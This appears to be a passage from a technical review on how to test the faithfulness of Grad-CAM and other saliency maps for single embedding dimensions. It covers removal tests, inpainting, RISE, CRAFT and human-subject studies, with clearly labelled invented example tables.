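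Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of each image before comparing them. The other randomizes the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

q = (ξ_random − ξ_trained)/ξ_trained

Here ξ is the entropy of the map's values, which is low if most of them are similar and high if they are spread out. All ten methods, including Grad-CAM, responded to randomization to some degree, but all scored poorly in absolute terms. In some settings Grad-CAM ranked slightly below maps of pure noise, which should have ranked last.

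The test takes less work for a single dimension. A researcher can leave the network unchanged, replace the readout's weights with random ones of similar size, and compare the new map with the original. If the two are nearly the same for many random readouts, the map shows little that is specific to the dimension. By Binder and colleagues' argument, some similarity is normal, so this version also gives only a yes-or-no result.

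### Recent evaluations

Several studies from 2026 tested how faithful Grad-CAM's heat maps are, again for class scores. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (the 2026 sign language study) tested Grad-CAM on 200 photographs of hand signs. It deleted pixels from each photograph, starting with those brightest in the heat map, and tracked the network's confidence. The area under the confidence curve was 0.081 for Grad-CAM and 0.110 for Grad-CAM++ (lower is better). In the reverse test, which starts from an empty image and restores the brightest pixels first, Grad-CAM scored 0.888 and Grad-CAM++ 0.774 (higher is better). The Grad-CAM++ maps were sharper but apparently did worse because they left out evidence that the network used.

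*AgroVisNet* (2026) ran similar tests on a plant disease classifier. Grad-CAM again beat Grad-CAM++ by 41.5% to 61.6% on "average drop", the loss of confidence when only the highlighted area remains visible. The researchers say this fits a network that gathers evidence from the whole leaf. But a larger map has an advantage on this measure regardless of which parts the network used, because it leaves more of the leaf visible. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) omits average drop because earlier work had found a flaw in it.

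Randomizing the upper layers of both the sign language and the plant disease networks made their Grad-CAM maps nearly uniform. The researchers count this as a pass, since the maps clearly depend on the trained weights. The maps would probably fail the entropy test of Hedström and colleagues, because a uniform map has very low entropy.

Comparisons with other methods also need care, because some methods produce the same map for every class. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) tested eight methods, including Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, on a transformer that reads breast scans. To compare the two kinds of method, the researchers also averaged the class-specific maps over all classes, replacing the ReLU with absolute gradients so that negative contributions counted too.

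*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for tissue images, warns that Grad-CAM's faithfulness can vary between datasets and tasks. It recommends reporting the chosen layer and running randomization and deletion tests. For an embedding, a researcher would have to run these tests for each dimension.

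## Testing whether a highlighted region drives the dimension

Even a faithful heat map shows where the evidence for a dimension lies, but not which property of that region matters. The bowl of a wineglass is transparent, round and made for drinking, so a map that is bright over the bowl fits "transparent", "round" and "drink-related" equally well. Heat maps for class scores have the same problem. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) discusses a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The heat map was brightest over the bird's black eye and a red stripe on its head, but it can't show whether the network used the stripe's colour, its shape or both.

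A viewer who knows the dimension's label will tend to assume, without noticing, that the labeled property explains the highlighting. If the label is "transparent" and the map highlights a bowl, the viewer sees a transparent bowl, though the dimension may be responding to its roundness. The map also describes a single photograph, so it can't show whether the dimension responds to bowls in general.

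### A removal test for one dimension

The simplest check is to hide the highlighted region and see whether the dimension's value falls. Hiding almost any part of a photograph changes its embedding, so the test needs controls.

1. Before looking at any maps, choose photographs from the dimension's whole range, including some that have the labelled property but a low value.
2. Compute each photograph's map and mark the brightest tenth of the image.
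3. Hide or blur that region, run the altered photograph through the network, and record the drop in eⱼ.
4. Repeat step 3 with about 20 regions of the same size and shape in random places.
5. Repeat it with the brightest tenth of the maps for other dimensions of the same photograph.
6. Compare the drops within each photograph, then average them separately for photographs with high, medium and low values.

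A map can easily beat random regions by finding the main object, because random regions often land on the background. Step 5 is a harder test because it compares the map with those of other dimensions, which usually cover parts of the same object.

The numbers in the next two tables are invented. Suppose that the photograph of the wineglass has a value of 2.4 on "transparent" and 1.8 on "round":

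| Hidden region (invented example) | "Transparent" | Drop | "Round" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | – | 1.8 | – |
| Brightest tenth for "transparent" | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Brightest tenth for "round" | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Random regions, average of 20 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.1 |

Each region matters most for its own dimension, as expected if the two maps are accurate and distinct. If hiding either region had lowered "transparent" by 1.4, both would still have had a larger effect than the random regions, but the "transparent" map would have shown little more than where the glass is. The comparison is uninformative if the two regions overlap almost completely, so it helps to report the overlap.

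The same test on 200 photographs might give these average drops in "transparent":

| Original value (invented example) | Photographs | Own region | Other dimensions' regions | Random regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 50 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Below 0.5 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The maps pass the test for images with high and medium values on the dimension. When the value is already low, removing the highlighted region can barely reduce it, although rescaling may have made those maps look just as vivid. If the low group includes many photographs of windows and glass jars, the label "transparent" is doubtful, even though the highlighted regions passed the test for the other images.

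It's tempting to save effort by hiding cells of the feature maps instead of pixels. In a network where the unrectified map adds up to the dimension's value, that test can't fail. Setting the activations to zero in a set of cells S lowers eⱼ by exactly

Σ_{p∈S} Mʲ(p)

which is the map's own total for those cells. Hiding pixels is a real test because it also changes the activations of neighbouring cells.

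### What to put in the hidden region

Whatever fills the hidden region can also affect the dimension. A grey disc might raise "round", and a blurred patch might lower "stringy" regardless of what it covers. The measured drop then combines the effect of losing the evidence with the effect of the filling. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) notes that masks and blurring tend to produce images unlike any in the dataset, so the network may respond to the image's unusual appearance. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that existing removal tests were often poor at distinguishing valid methods' maps from randomly generated ones.

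*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews two attempts to correct this for class scores. The first, ROAR, retrains the network on images with parts removed, so that gaps are no longer unfamiliar input. ROAR is poorly suited to testing a single dimension because retraining may rotate the embedding, and dimension 208 would then no longer match the original dimension 208. The second, ROAD, fills the gap with estimated pixel values and needs no retraining. Its developers also showed that the shape of the mask can leak information about the class. For example, a wineglass-shaped gap still suggests a wineglass, so a plain rectangle over the region is safer.

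Inpainting uses a generative model to fill a removed region with plausible content. *What Do They See?* (2026) used it to remove objects from driving scenes, one object per altered image. The researchers preferred it to colour fills, blurring and pasted patches because, with inpainting, a change in the output should reflect the missing object rather than an artefact of the edit.

Inpainting has its own weaknesses. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) points out that the generator fills the region with whatever it predicts belongs there and may also alter content outside the mask. To check the first problem, the researchers remade all their images with a different kind of inpainting model and repeated the evaluation. In the wineglass photograph, a generator might well replace the glass with a tumbler, which also belongs on a table. The "transparent" value would barely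 fall and the region would wrongly seem unimportant, so someone has to look at the filled images. Copying the original pixels back outside the mask solves the second problem, and inpainting the control regions in the same way keeps the comparison fair.

None of these fillings shows which property matters, because removing the bowl removes its transparency, its roundness and its link to drinking all at once. A controlled edit changes only one property, for example by frosting the glass without changing its outline, or by making the bowl square but leaving it clear. If frosting lowered the "transparent" dimension from 2.4 to 0.9 and squaring lowered it only to 2.3 (again invented numbers), that would support the label much better than any heat map could. Mahner and colleagues take the same approach when they edit colour, shape and background.

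### Occlusion maps and RISE

Some methods build the whole heat map from removals and need no gradients. To make an occlusion map, a program slides a square mask across the photograph and records how far the target falls at each position. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used a grey square this way to check whether a classifier relied on the object or its surroundings. It also found that covering the region a feature map responds to sharply reduced that map's activity, which is a removal test for one internal part of a network. *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) describes the procedure for a single neuron, and it applies unchanged to an embedding dimension.

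The result depends on the size of the square. Selvaraju and colleagues tried widths from 10 to 90 pixels and judged 35 a good compromise between sharp detail and a smooth appearance.

*RISE* (2018) replaces the sliding square with many random masks, each of which hides several parts of the photograph at once. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from the masks' soft edges, the score of a pixel i is the average output over all the masks that leave it visible. For dimension j, this is

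aⱼ(i) = E[eⱼ(x ⊙ m) | mᵢ = 1]

where x is the photograph, m is a random mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel.

Hiding several parts at once helps when the evidence is redundant. In the earlier example, e = min(1, A_left + A_right), the dimension levels off at 1. If both activations are 1 and each half of the photograph controls one of them, hiding either half alone leaves e at 1, so an occlusion map made with a small square is blank, as the gradient-based maps were. If RISE hides each half independently with probability one half, e averages 1 over the masks that leave the left half visible and 0.75 over all masks. The right half scores the same, so both halves stand out. A photograph with two wineglasses could behave like this for "transparent", and a removal test that hides only one glass would underestimate its importance.

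A region that has no influence on the dimension gets the overall average, 0.75 in this example, instead of zero. Only the differences between regions are meaningful, so the program should subtract the average before anyone interprets the colours.

RISE is slow because it needs thousands of masked images for each photograph, according to *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026). However, each forward pass returns the whole embedding, so the same masks can produce maps for every dimension. RISE also works on any network, since it uses neither gradients nor internal activations. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* therefore uses it as a control. If RISE is as faithful as a method with access to the network's internals, that access has brought no benefit. But RISE blacks out parts of the picture, so it shares the problem of unnatural images.

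The gaze study by Kämmer and colleagues uses RISE maps of single human dimensions. The maps came from DimPred, a model whose developers had also used RISE to find the image regions behind each predicted dimension. These maps have a firmer basis than gradient-based maps because they record actual changes in the predicted value. Comparing each map's region with the regions for the other dimensions would test the maps more directly than comparing them with gaze.

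### Maps with example images

Another way to recover the missing property is to show examples of what a dimension responds to beside its heat map. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, do this with dimensions that they call concepts. They cut photographs of one class into crops, average the activations of each crop over all positions, and use non-negative matrix factorization to find concepts that approximately reproduce those averages. For a new photograph with averaged activations a, the concept values u are the non-negative numbers that minimize

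‖a − Wu‖²

where each column of W is one concept. Fel and colleagues then run Grad-CAM with one entry of u as the target. A CRAFT map is therefore a Grad-CAM map of a single embedding dimension, and the crops with the highest values on that dimension appear next to it.

The values come from an optimization rather than a fixed formula, so Fel and colleagues compute the gradient by implicit differentiation, which calculates how the solution shifts when the activations change slightly. For example, suppose there are two channels, the first concept is (1, 0), the second is (1, 1) and the activations (a₁, a₂) are (3, 1). The values are then 2 and 1, since 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) = (3, 1). As long as both values stay positive, the first equals a₁ − a₂, and its gradient is (1, −1). More activity in the second channel lowers the first concept's value because the second concept accounts for more of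 the activations. An increase in one CRAFT concept can therefore lower another, which does not happen with many other dimensions, and a negative region in one map may belong to another concept.

In one example, a ResNet classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. An ordinary heat map didn't explain the mistake. The two most influential concepts covered the ground and the astronaut's trousers, and their crops came from photographs of dirt and ski pants, both common in pictures of shovels. People still name the concepts by looking at the crops, so the names are guesses, but the crops narrow the possibilities considerably.

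Concept Relevance Propagation, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, also combines maps with examples, but its maps have a different meaning. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class score back through the network. If unit j has relevance Rⱼ and received a total input of zⱼ, of which unit i supplied zᵢⱼ, then unit i gets

(zᵢⱼ/zⱼ) Rⱼ

To explain one channel, the program passes back only the relevance that flows through that channel. The resulting map shows where the channel contributed to the class score. A Grad-CAM map of the channel instead shows which regions raised the channel's value, even if no class depends on that channel.

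Achtibat and colleagues choose example images in which a channel contributed most to a prediction, because the network may not use the channel in the images that activate it most. Four channels in a VGG-16 network responded to buttons and keys, partly in the same places. The channels for round buttons counted in favour of the class "remote control", while the one for typical keyboard layouts counted against it. Another channel mainly detected the lettering of watermarks but also responded to a puma's whiskers and to spider webs. A heat map of one photograph would not have shown that the button and keyboard channels had opposite effects, or that the watermark channel responded to such different things.

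### Whether heat maps help people predict a network

If a heat map conveys how a network works, people who have seen such maps should be better at predicting the network's behaviour. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this with 1,150 online participants in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the network's predictions and, in most groups, an explanation. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without explanations. A method's "utility" is the accuracy of participants who trained with it divided by the accuracy of those who trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the method helped.

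There were three tasks. In the first, a biased network told huskies from wolves by the background. The second involved two families of leaves that are hard for laypeople to distinguish, and the third involved two species of fox that the network often confused. Fel and colleagues later ran the same tests on CRAFT:

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
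| Occlusion map | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| CRAFT, crops only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, crops and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

Grad-CAM helped people discover the background bias. In the last session, they predicted 84.1% of the network's answers, compared with 62.9% without explanations. Its gain on the leaves was not statistically significant, and no method helped with the foxes.

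The last two rows probably come closest to measuring how much single-dimension Grad-CAM maps help a human user. Adding the maps to the crops raised utility by 0.15 for the huskies and wolves, by 0.03 for the leaves and not at all for the foxes. But participants were predicting classes, not the values of the dimensions.

Colin and colleagues also examined why heat maps sometimes fail. Faithfulness, which they measured by deleting the highlighted pixels, did not predict which methods were useful. The visual similarity between the two classes' highlighted regions was a better predictor. When a heat map highlights the ears of both foxes, for example, it doesn't show whether the network responds to their width or their pointed tips. This is a plausible explanation for the where-versus-what limit, but it rests on six methods and three tasks that also differed in other ways.

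In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied whether explanations help people notice errors, with 50 participants for each combination of method and task. When participants saw one prediction about a bird with its Grad-CAM map, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. In another task, they saw maps for four possible species, without the names, and picked the one they thought was correct. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected by chance. When they instead guessed which species the network had chosen, they succeeded 53.6% of the time even when the network was wrong, so the maps did convey something about the network.

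On everyday photographs, showing people the correct label slightly lowered their performance. Kim and colleagues suggest that the label may lead people to favour maps that neatly cover the named object. The same could happen when a researcher judges a dimension's map while seeing the dimension's label.

Achtibat and colleagues asked participants to decide whether a black border around an image had influenced a classifier. With Concept Relevance Propagation, participants were right in 89.1% of cases where the border had influenced the classifier and 72.6% of cases where it had not. The figures for Grad-CAM were 74.9% and 52.6%, so people who saw its maps often thought the border had an influence when it had none. Participants who saw integrated gradients did little better than guessing but were the most confident.

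In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) systematically reviewed 68 such studies, 47 of which compared heat maps with no explanation. Heat maps improved performance in 55.3% of the 47, worsened it in 29.8% and had no detectable effect in 70.2%. These percentages overlap because one study could report several outcomes, and they don't measure the size of the effects. The evidence for benefits was most consistent when people were looking for a bias in the network.

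More recent studies have improved on this design. Participants in *VITAL* (2025) used visualizations to predict how changes such as covering part of an image would affect specific parts of a network. This is almost the right task for an embedding dimension, but the study compared feature visualizations, not heat maps. *VisionLogic* (2025) applied a similar training and testing procedure to three concept methods, including CRAFT, and displayed all the explanations as boxes so that differences in presentation would not determine the result. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) scored participants separately on predicting the network's choice and on identifying the bird.

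*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) asked 200 people which object a heat map was about, without showing them the text prompt behind it. Each photograph contained at least two different objects. A similar blind test would suit embedding dimensions, with "transparent" and "round" among the possible answers. If people couldn't tell the maps for those two dimensions apart, the maps would not be evidence for either label.

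In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether an explanation was sufficient and whether they trusted the classification. Such ratings are weak evidence of understanding, since people in the border study were confident while guessing. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), participants with heat maps intervened less often in the model's decisions, but they also reported giving its predictions little weight. Some researchers now replace human participants with language models to save time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanation, in which case a correct prediction is not evidence that the explanation is useful.

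### Using a heat map as a hypothesis

A heat map is a quick way to decide what to test, since it needs only one backward pass. It can highlight a table under a glass that nobody had considered as evidence for "transparent", and the removal test or an edit can then show whether the table affects the dimension. Müller reports that professional developers use heat maps similarly, to form and check ideas about which features a network uses.

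Achtibat and colleagues, for example, made a heat map for a photograph of a safe. It was bright in a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a watermark. They identified the 20 channels most relevant to that region and switched them off one after another. The watermark had helped the network recognize the safe, but the network could still do so without it. From the heat map alone, someone could easily have concluded that the network recognized safes by their watermarks.

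Stopping too early seems to be common. Müller describes developers who found an apparent problem in a few examples and then stopped looking. A misleading map can also bias later tests, because researchers rarely edit regions that the map doesn't highlight. The random regions in the removal test offer some protection against this. If hiding one of them lowers the dimension's value more than hiding the highlighted region does, the map probably missed a region that matters.
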